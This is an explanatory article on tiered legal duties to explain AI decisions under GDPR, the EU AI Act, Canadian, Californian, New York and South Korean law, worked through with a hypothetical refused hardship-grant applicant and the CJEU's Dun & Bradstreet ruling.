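# Tiered legal requirements for explainable AI, and whether frontier systems can meet them

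## What it means to require an explanation from an AI system

An explainability mandate is a legal duty to give reasons for an AI system's output, or an account of it. A lender that uses software to turn down a loan may have to tell the applicant why. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot may have to document how it built and tested the underlying model. Both duties count as explanation, but they have little else in common. Lawmakers rarely impose the same duties on every system. They sort systems into tiers, each with its own duties, based on what a system is for, how much it affects people, or how capable it is.

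An administrative AI system makes or supports decisions about a person's entitlements, duties or access to services. It may be run by a public body or by a firm such as a bank. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Most are currently large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text. One system can be both, since "administrative" refers to what a system is used for and "frontier" to how capable it is. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as production infrastructure, already used in finance, healthcare and law. When a benefits office uses a frontier model to assess claims, the organisation that developed the model is the provider, and the office, which uses it to make decisions, is the deployer.

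In a hypothetical case, an office refuses a woman a hardship grant. She has one child, arrears she can document, and 640 euros a month left after rent. The office might have used a points table, which adds up points for each fact about an applicant; a statistical model that learned its rule from past cases; or a frontier language model that read her file. Her refusal letter could have the same wording whichever system the office used, but how far anyone could vouch for the reasons in it would differ greatly.

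### Four meanings of "transparency"

Laws and policy papers often promise her "transparency", and the word covers at least four different disclosures.

The office could simply tell her that it used AI, and a line at the foot of the letter would be enough. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) traces the concern behind this kind of disclosure to a 1973 US government report, which held that no system of personal records should exist in secret. The EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, has a modern version of this rule for systems that deal directly with people.

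The provider could instead publish documents about the model. *Transparency and explainability in AI systems* (Saurajen, Horder and Yuan, 2025), a law-firm survey, lists what the AI Act requires for general-purpose models, including technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation and a summary of the training data. Even excellent documents of this kind would contain nothing about hardship grants or about her.

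Another kind of explanation describes how the system works in general. The office would set out which facts count and roughly how they combine. Chinese rules from 2022 require something similar of internet platforms, which must disclose the principles, purposes and mechanisms of their recommendation algorithms.

What she probably wants, though, is the reasons for one output, her own refusal.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguish explaining how a system functions from explaining the reasons for a specific decision. They add that before a decision, an organisation can explain only how its system functions, because there are no reasons yet to give. Afterwards it can explain either. They make an exception for a simple model that the organisation discloses in full, because people can then work out in advance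 what it will decide about them. With the points table, the woman could have calculated her own score before she applied.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be specific and clear but still wrong. The field's standard terms for this problem come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. It can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an add-on component that learned to write explanations from ones written by humans. This component will produce fluent, sensible reasons, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the model did.

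Suppose the refusal letter tells the woman that 640 euros is too much to qualify, when the system actually refused her because of the wording of a note in her file. She will spend her appeal on bank statements instead of challenging the note. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A judge with no explanation would at least know that something was missing. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all in this situation.

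Even a careful reader cannot tell whether an explanation faithfully describes how the model worked. Readers can only judge whether it convinces them, since they would not need the explanation if they already knew that. A caseworker who reads the letter and finds it sensible has therefore checked only its plausibility. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can change with the task and the model, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

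Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable. An explanation is simpler than the thing it explains, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will diverge from what the model does. (This doesn't apply to a points table, because the office can disclose the whole rule.) Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and inputs, and whether that is enough for the use at hand. But somebody has to set the threshold for "faithful enough". Saurajen and colleagues observe that the AI Act contains no test for when a system's outputs are sufficiently explainable, and they expect the courts to work one out case by case.

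### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation accounts for the system's behaviour on all inputs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses "Why did my loan get rejected?" as an example of a question that calls for a local explanation. Its example of a global explanation is a set of equations for the spread of an epidemic, which anyone who has them can use to simulate the spread under any conditions they choose.

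*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) puts the distinction formally. Let f be the model and X the set of possible inputs. An explanation is a second model, of low complexity, whose outputs stay close to those of f over some region of X. If the region takes in every input that matters for the task, the explanation is global. For a local explanation, the region shrinks to a ball around one case x\*:

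B_r(x\*) = { x in X : d(x, x\*) ≤ r }

Here d measures how far apart two inputs are, and r is the radius of the ball. In the grant case, x\* is the woman's file, and the ball holds applicants much like her, perhaps with 20 euros more a month or slightly smaller arrears. Somebody has to choose r and decide whether a second child is "further away" than another 100 euros of income, and those choices affect what the explanation will contain. The definition also covers only whether outputs agree. A simple rule could match the model's output for every applicant in the ball but compute it differently, so an explanation can be accurate in this sense without being faithful.

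According to *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), people affected by a decision need local explanations, while developers may want local or global ones, depending on what they are trying to fix. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) points out that anyone who understands a model globally can explain any single prediction, whereas combining local explanations only approaches a global one. This difference matters most for discrimination. Selbst and Barocas note that a refused borrower sees only her own outcome. She cannot learn from her refusal letter, however honest, whether the lender turns down people of her sex or ethnicity more often than others.

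### Why a points table can be read and a neural network cannot

The obvious remedy for a secret rule is to publish it. That works for a points table, which fits on a page. A person can look up each fact, add the points by hand, compare the total with the pass mark and get the same answer as the computer. Selbst and Barocas treat the ability to run a model in one's head as a minimum condition for understanding it, and they name four properties that help: the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes, it always moves in the same direction, it does not jump, and there are few inputs to track.

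A neural network has none of this. It converts the file into a long list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using other numbers learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and repeats this process through many layers. Training sets the learned numbers by repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction reduces the model's errors. Nobody chose any of them to represent arrears or a child, and each one's effect on the answer depends on many others and on the file.

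A large language model can have billions of these numbers. If the provider printed them all, someone reading one every second without a break would need almost 32 years per billion, and would still understand no better why the woman was refused. Even the engineers who built the network cannot read it this way, so neither disclosure nor expertise removes the obstacle. Selbst and Barocas call this condition inscrutability, meaning that the rules are too many, too complex and too entangled for anyone to understand by inspection. A learned statistical model can fall almost anywhere between the table and the network, depending on its form and size.

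An explanation can show the woman which rule the office applied to her and still leave her with no idea whether the rule makes sense. Selbst and Barocas cite a real credit-scoring system from around the 1970s that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months. The score fell to 30 after six months and 27 after a year and a half, and returned to 39 only after seven and a half years. The rule is easy to follow, but hardly anyone could say why it should work that way. Selbst and Barocas call such rules "nonintuitive", and they think much of the debate confuses this with inscrutability.

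### Where the duty came from

The duty to give reasons is older than computers, and it was never universal. In the United States, Congress passed the *Administrative Procedure Act* in 1946. Its current text, as archived by OpenJurist, requires a federal agency that denies a written request to give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the grounds are self-explanatory. In 1970, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of people about to lose their welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. Their situation was close to that of the hardship grant, except that they were already receiving the money. The Court held that the official need not write a full opinion but should state the reasons and indicate the evidence.

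Elsewhere, the duty to give reasons varies. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) maintains that administrative law contains no general duty to give reasons, and that courts mostly review whether the decision-maker followed a proper process. The Supreme Court of India derived such a duty from natural justice in 2010, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets it as covering administrative decisions regardless of what tool assisted the official. The requirement also depends on the type of decision within a single legal system. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) notes that US judges must explain a criminal sentence but can rule on a request for a hearing with almost no explanation, and that juries don't have to explain their decisions.

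Credit law extended the duty to explain to private firms and to decisions made by scoring formulas. The U.S. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating. From March 1977, the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* entitled refused applicants to a statement of the "specific reasons". Selbst and Barocas say these notices were meant to alert people that a lender had acted against them, teach them what they might change, and discourage discrimination by making lenders account for themselves. Under the implementing rules, a lender cannot just reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so lenders had to explain decisions made by formulas decades before neural networks became a concern.

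In Europe, the debate began in earnest with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law adopted in 2016 and in effect since 2018. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, wrote that the law would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They relied on Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and requires safeguards, and on the articles that entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". They also anticipated the technical difficulty, noting that linear models are easy to interpret and neural networks are perhaps the hardest case.

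Wachter and colleagues replied that no such right existed. Article 22 lists human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a chance to contest the decision, but it does not mention explanation. The word appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and guides interpretation but is not binding. They considered the omission deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation and the negotiators left it out of the article. Organisations must provide "meaningful information" when they collect the data, before there is any decision to explain. They concluded that people had only a "right to be informed" about how a system functions.

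Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, conceded that no single provision of the GDPR is labelled a right to explanation, but denied that the right was "illusory". *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) called the combination of article and recital a "strange mishmash" that national authorities might read in different ways. Much of the dispute was about which kind of transparency "logic involved" refers to. The narrow reading would require the office to give the woman only a general description, which it could have given her before she applied. The broad reading would require it to tell her how it had assessed her 640 euros, her child and her arrears. The question stayed open until the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), largely settled it in favour of people like her.

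## How laws sort AI systems into tiers, and what each tier must disclose

The GDPR applies the same rules to every automated decision it covers, whether a simple formula or a neural network produced it. Newer rules sort systems into tiers, either by their use and effect on people or by their capability. Because capability is hard to measure, laws that sort by it use training computation as a proxy, and sometimes the developer's revenue.

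### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government sorts AI systems by use and effect, using its own scoring system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, launched the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019. The directive binds departments but not banks or private employers. It covers any technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker, from hand-written rules to neural networks.

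The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that support a decision without making it. For instance, Veterans Affairs Canada published an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) for its *Claim Summary Tool*, which uses AI to pick out key details from disability-benefit applications, even though an employee decides every case.

That assessment is a questionnaire that a department fills in at the start of design and again before launch. The current version, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Up to 55 of those points are for the data, 52 for the impact on people, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department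 has done to reduce the risks.

The second total matters only if it reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points. Call the risk score R and the mitigation score M:

current score = 0.85 × R if M is at least 80% of 77; otherwise current score = R

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26–50% is Level II (moderate), 51–75% is Level III (high), and 76–100% is Level IV (very high).

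The level determines what the department must explain. The 2023 version of the directive required departments to publish a general explanation of common results at the lowest level, and to send people an explanation with any refusal at higher levels. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make systems more transparent, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft for that revision, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept both kinds of explanation and specified what each must contain.

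Under the draft, a department using a Level I system must publish a plain-language account of how the system works in general (a global explanation). It covers the system's role, the data and their source, the criteria for evaluating the data, and the main factors behind a decision. From Level II upwards, the department must also give a local explanation to anyone it refuses a benefit or service, or takes regulatory action against. This covers the reason for the decision, the main factors behind the system's output, and how officials used that output. The draft's example of those factors is "a description of the decision tree, scoring or weights of certain factors".

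A points table could easily meet that requirement, but a frontier language model contains nothing comparable to describe. The draft has no separate wording for such models.

The duty to explain doesn't increase after Level II, but other safeguards do. A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

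Suppose a Canadian department ran the hardship grant and its system had a risk score of 90. That is 53% of the maximum, or Level III, so an official would have to make the final decision. If the department also earned 62 mitigation points, the score would fall to 76.5, or 45%. The system would drop to Level II, where it could refuse the woman without an official looking at her file. The department would owe her the same explanation at either level. The deduction is routine. In one assessment that the Government of Canada published under an older version of the questionnaire, it reduced a raw score of 54 to 46, and the system was rated Level II.

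Questions about the algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs, account for less than 9% of the available risk points. An opaque system can therefore be placed at almost the same level as an interpretable one, and the department using it will owe the same explanation with far less to base it on. That is defensible, since a person's need for reasons depends on what they stand to lose, not on the software. The instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown is harder to defend, because a department that knows little about a vendor's model could get a lower score as a result.

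### The risk classes of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act also sorts systems mainly by use, but it relies on lists instead of a score. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are the next tier, and most of the Act's duties apply to them. A third group, including chatbots and image generators, has only transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Most other systems have no specific disclosure duties under the Act.

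A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use appears in Annex III. That annex has eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes.

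Essential services include credit scoring and systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. The hardship grant would normally fall into this category.

However, Article 6 exempts a listed system from the class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. A European version of the Canadian claim summariser might be exempt, depending on whether its summaries amount to profiling.

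The Act might not cover the points table. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, requires that an AI system "infers" how to generate its outputs, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A table that officials drew up by hand would therefore fall outside the EU's tiers, though Canada's directive would cover it.

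Providers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for deployers, and must register most Annex III systems in an EU database. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and Article 86 gives some of those people a right to an explanation.

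The main high-risk requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. This law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (discussed in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), also moved the date for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 and added two prohibited practices from 2 December 2026. It did not change the general start date for the transparency duties, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that these have applied since 2 August 2026.

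According to Modulos, a compliance software company, systems already on the market are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that introduced its system in November 2027 could run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before those duties applied.

### How the AI Act treats general-purpose models

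The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, because a model that can draft a letter, write software or assess a grant application cannot be classified by use. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, more than two years before the main requirements for benefit and credit systems. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, or images or video from text.

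Article 53 sets out the basic duties. The provider must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who keeps the documentation available to the authorities.

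Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

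For a standard language model, engineers estimate training computation with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is how many learned numbers the model has, and D is how many tokens, or word fragments, are in the training text. For each token, each learned number takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust that number during training. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion learned numbers and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is almost four times the European threshold but well below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use.

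Training computation is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before they train a model, whereas they might argue for months about whether the model is "capable". But it is only a rough guide to capability. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and a small model can learn a good deal from the outputs of a larger one. Any fixed threshold will therefore miss some capable models, which is why the Commission's power to designate them individually matters.

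Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, and another chapter covers copyright. The safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, calls for providers to write a risk framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider enforcement role for it among the July amendments.

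### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier models. New York passed the RAISE Act the same year, then replaced its text with a version that closely follows California's law. The new version's transparency section takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, that total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

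Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model. The New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists the contents: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks.

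The New York bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A system that wrongly refused hardship grants to thousands of families would not pose a catastrophic risk under this definition.

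Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. If death or serious injury is an imminent danger, the limit in both states is 24 hours. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. New York's bill exempts these summaries and the incident reports from the state's freedom-of-information law, and developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish.

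The revenue threshold reflects what a company can afford more than what its model can do. A developer with $400 million in revenue could train a model as powerful as a larger rival's and still not have to publish a risk framework. It would have to report incidents, but the bill's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Those penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue for them, because the bill gives private individuals no right to sue.

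### South Korea's combined approach

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sorts systems by both use and training compute. Its "high-impact" tier covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including hiring, loan screening and decisions by public bodies about who qualifies for public services. A separate tier covers systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet further criteria in the government's implementing decree.

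Article 34 requires businesses that provide high-impact systems to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. The duty applies only as far as explanation is technically possible, so a business with a very opaque model could argue that it owes very little. For the high-computation tier, Article 32 requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry, but it doesn't mention explaining the system's results.

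### Whether any capability tier requires reasons

The table compares the main tiers. The Canadian rows follow the 2024 draft.

| Tier | Trigger | Who must disclose | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Level I | Score up to 25% | Federal department | Public | How the system works in general |
| Canada, Levels II–IV | Score above 25% | Federal department | Public; people it refuses or takes regulatory action against | General account; reasons for the individual decision |
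| EU, high-risk | Listed use or regulated product | Provider and deployer | Authorities, deployers, people affected | Documentation and instructions; notice and, for some, an explanation |
| EU, general-purpose | Broad range of tasks | Provider | AI Office, companies that build on the model, public | Technical documents; summary of training content |
| EU, systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Provider | AI Office | Risk assessments and serious incidents |
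| California and New York, frontier | Above 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Public and state | Basic facts about the model; critical safety incidents |
| California and New York, large developer | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Developer | Public and state | Risk framework, summaries of risk assessments |
| South Korea, high-impact | Listed use with significant effects | Business providing the system | Users and people affected | Notice; result and main criteria, where technically possible |
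| South Korea, high-computation | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus further criteria | Developer | Science ministry | Results of risk management |

None of the capability tiers requires anyone to give reasons for an individual output, though a few provisions come close. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, a model's technical documentation must state what the model is designed to optimise for and the "relevance of the different parameters", "as applicable". This is part of a description of the model's design, written for the AI Office, although read literally it would require an explanation of the inside of the network. The Code of Practice mentions ways of making a model's written reasoning transparent, but only as an example of an emerging safety measure that providers might use.

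Under the New York bill, incident reports must give the "reasons" an event counts as a critical safety incident. Developers must also justify major changes to their risk frameworks and, where possible, their redactions. These rules all require developers to explain their own choices, not the model's.

One argument for leaving reasons out of these laws is that they are meant to prevent disasters, and a risk assessment before release is more useful for that than an explanation of one answer among billions. The developer may also know nothing about the applicant or the rules for the grant. But only the developer may be able to inspect the model's internal computation. If an explanation depends on that computation, a deployer who alone has the duty to explain may be unable to meet it. New York's bill leaves duties under other laws untouched, so a lender that uses a frontier model must still give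 refused applicants reasons under credit law.

### The hardship grant in two tiers

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and has $2 billion in revenue. It offers the model in California, New York and the EU, and a European benefits office uses it to assess applications for a hardship grant. The company counts as a large frontier developer under both states' laws, and the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The company therefore publishes a risk framework and a report on the model, and it gives the AI Office the model's documentation and reports of any serious incidents.

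The office's system belongs to a second tier because it assesses benefit claims. Once the high-risk rules apply, its provider must supply documentation and instructions, and that provider may be the office itself. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system already on the market so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If the office adapts an ordinary chatbot subscription to decide on grants, it could become both provider and deployer.

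The original provider would normally have to give the office the information and technical access it needs to comply. But Article 25 lifts this duty if the provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could be enough, and the office would then be legally required to document a model it can't inspect.

The woman would have to ask the office why she was refused. She could also write to the developer, since New York requires it to publish a way for people to contact it, but the transparency section doesn't require it to reply.

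## What a person must be told about an automated decision

In Europe, the woman would claim an explanation from the benefits office, not from the company that trained the model. The GDPR and the AI Act each give her a possible basis for the claim. If she had applied for a loan instead, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive would give her another. A GDPR case about a phone contract provides the fullest account of what such an explanation must contain.

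### A dispute over ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer known as CK a 10-euro-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. CK went to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told her.

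The agency had given CK only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score suggested her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had turned her down because the agency had assessed her as a poor risk for payments of ten euros a month.

A federal court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and its decision became final. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, then decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told CK nothing new. CK challenged the city's decision in court. The Vienna administrative court now had to work out exactly what the agency owed her, and it appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list had four items:

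- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had given CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court was unsure whether the GDPR required this much disclosure, particularly where other people's data or trade secrets were involved, and referred the question to the CJEU.

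### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Wachter and colleagues had read such wording as a right to a general description of the system. In February 2025, the CJEU held that the article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

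The Court reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right. Article 22 entitles people to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons. The Court also relied on Recital 71, the non-binding passage at the centre of the earlier academic dispute.

The word "actually" amounts to a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful, so a letter with sensible but false reasons would not comply. The Court added that if the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the result it had shown her, the agency had to explain the difference.

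The CJEU did not, however, give CK a direct way to test the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to verify it. The CJEU answered that she was entitled to an explanation and could check her personal data through the ordinary right of access. Someone who receives a false explanation based on correct data may therefore never notice the error.

The Court also held that neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The expert's list would have given CK plenty of information that a statistician could use, but the list alone would not have met the duty to explain.

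An organisation also can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is too complicated. The benefits office has to tell the woman which of her personal data it used and find a simple way to convey the criteria it relied on, rather than send her billions of learned numbers. The Court did not say what happens if nobody can identify those criteria.

The Court of Justice suggested that, for profiling like CK's, a national court "could" find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The office might write that it would have approved the grant if the woman had had 560 euros left after rent instead of 640. Such an explanation is short and clear, and an organisation can produce it by rerunning the system on altered data, without examining its inner workings.

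But a counterfactual describes how the output changes, which isn't quite the same as describing the procedure the system applied. Suppose the wording of a note in her file had made the system stricter about income. The sentence about 560 euros would still be true, but she wouldn't learn about the note from it. The Court let national judges decide when a counterfactual is enough, and they would have good grounds to ask for more in a case like this.

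### Who sees a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was secrecy. The CJEU ruled that if an organisation thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

A person's right of access must be weighed against business secrecy case by case. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. Secrecy can justify giving a person less information, but not withholding all of it.

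This works well for a credit agency that owns its formula, but less well for an office that rents access to a frontier model. The office can give a judge the woman's file, its instructions to the model and the model's output, but not the model's computation, which the office has never been able to see.

### When a score is already a decision

The GDPR right to an explanation applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. That wording seemed to let both credit agencies and banks avoid giving an explanation, because the agency could say that it only supplied a score and the bank could say that its own staff made the decision.

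The CJEU closed most of that gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21, *SCHUFA Holding*. A lender had refused a person a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the person asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency explained its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, it is one when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the person might be unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would owe none and the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. CK could therefore pursue Dun & Bradstreet,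 although the phone company had turned her away.

It is less clear how far this helps when a system and the official who uses it belong to the same organisation, because the answer then depends on whether the official really decides. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry, note that a human in the process must have both the training and the authority to depart from the system's proposal. If a caseworker may not overrule the system, their involvement doesn't take the decision outside Article 22. The case is harder when the caseworker can overrule the system but seldom does. Under a widespread reading before *SCHUFA*, a habit of deferring to the system did not bring a decision under Article 22.

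### Three European rights compared

Article 86 of the AI Act partly addresses that weakness. Wendehorst and Dorffner report that the European Parliament added it fairly late, in 2023, and that its drafters deliberately made it broader than Article 22. It covers decisions a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system, even if a human makes the final choice. Wendehorst and Dorffner think this includes any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome.

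The Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, is broader still, though it covers only consumer credit. Under Article 18(8), the right arises whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if the lender approves the loan or the software isn't AI.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
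| Trigger | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Adverse decision with such effects, based on output from an Annex III high-risk system (except critical infrastructure) | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing |
| If a human makes the final decision | Usually outside, unless the human relies strongly on a score or has no real authority | Covered | Covered |
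| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the data processing | The deployer | The lender |
| What the explanation covers | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 August 2026 on paper | 20 November 2026, through national law |

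The AI Act's requirement differs slightly from the GDPR's: the explanation must cover the system's "role" and the "main elements of the decision". The main elements could include matters unrelated to the model, such as a caseworker's own view of the woman's arrears. A description of the system's role tells her how much of the refusal came from software. An office could describe both honestly without explaining how the model turned her file into a recommendation. However, according to the Act's preamble, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and such a vague letter would hardly do so.

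Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses, notes that Article 86 gives no detailed instructions on what information a company must provide. When a credit agency calculates a score and another company uses it, the manual concludes that the right is probably enforceable against the agency, which is the deployer because it uses the AI system under its own authority.

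Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. For a fully automated refusal, the woman would therefore rely on the GDPR, and a borrower would often rely on the credit directive. Article 86 matters most when a caseworker considers the model's recommendation and then signs the letter, which is how many public bodies are likely to use a frontier model.

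The credit directive adds a right to human intervention. The borrower can ask for an explanation, express her view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that the directive also bars lenders from considering special categories of data, such as health, or information from social networks. An honest explanation would show the borrower if the lender had broken those rules.

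People who work through apps, such as delivery riders, have a further right under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, which Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) highlight in *The Right to Explanation*. The article entitles them to an explanation as part of a right to human review. For the most serious decisions, including suspending a worker's account, the platform must give written reasons. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

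### Whether Article 86 already applies

The July 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether it also postponed the right to an explanation.

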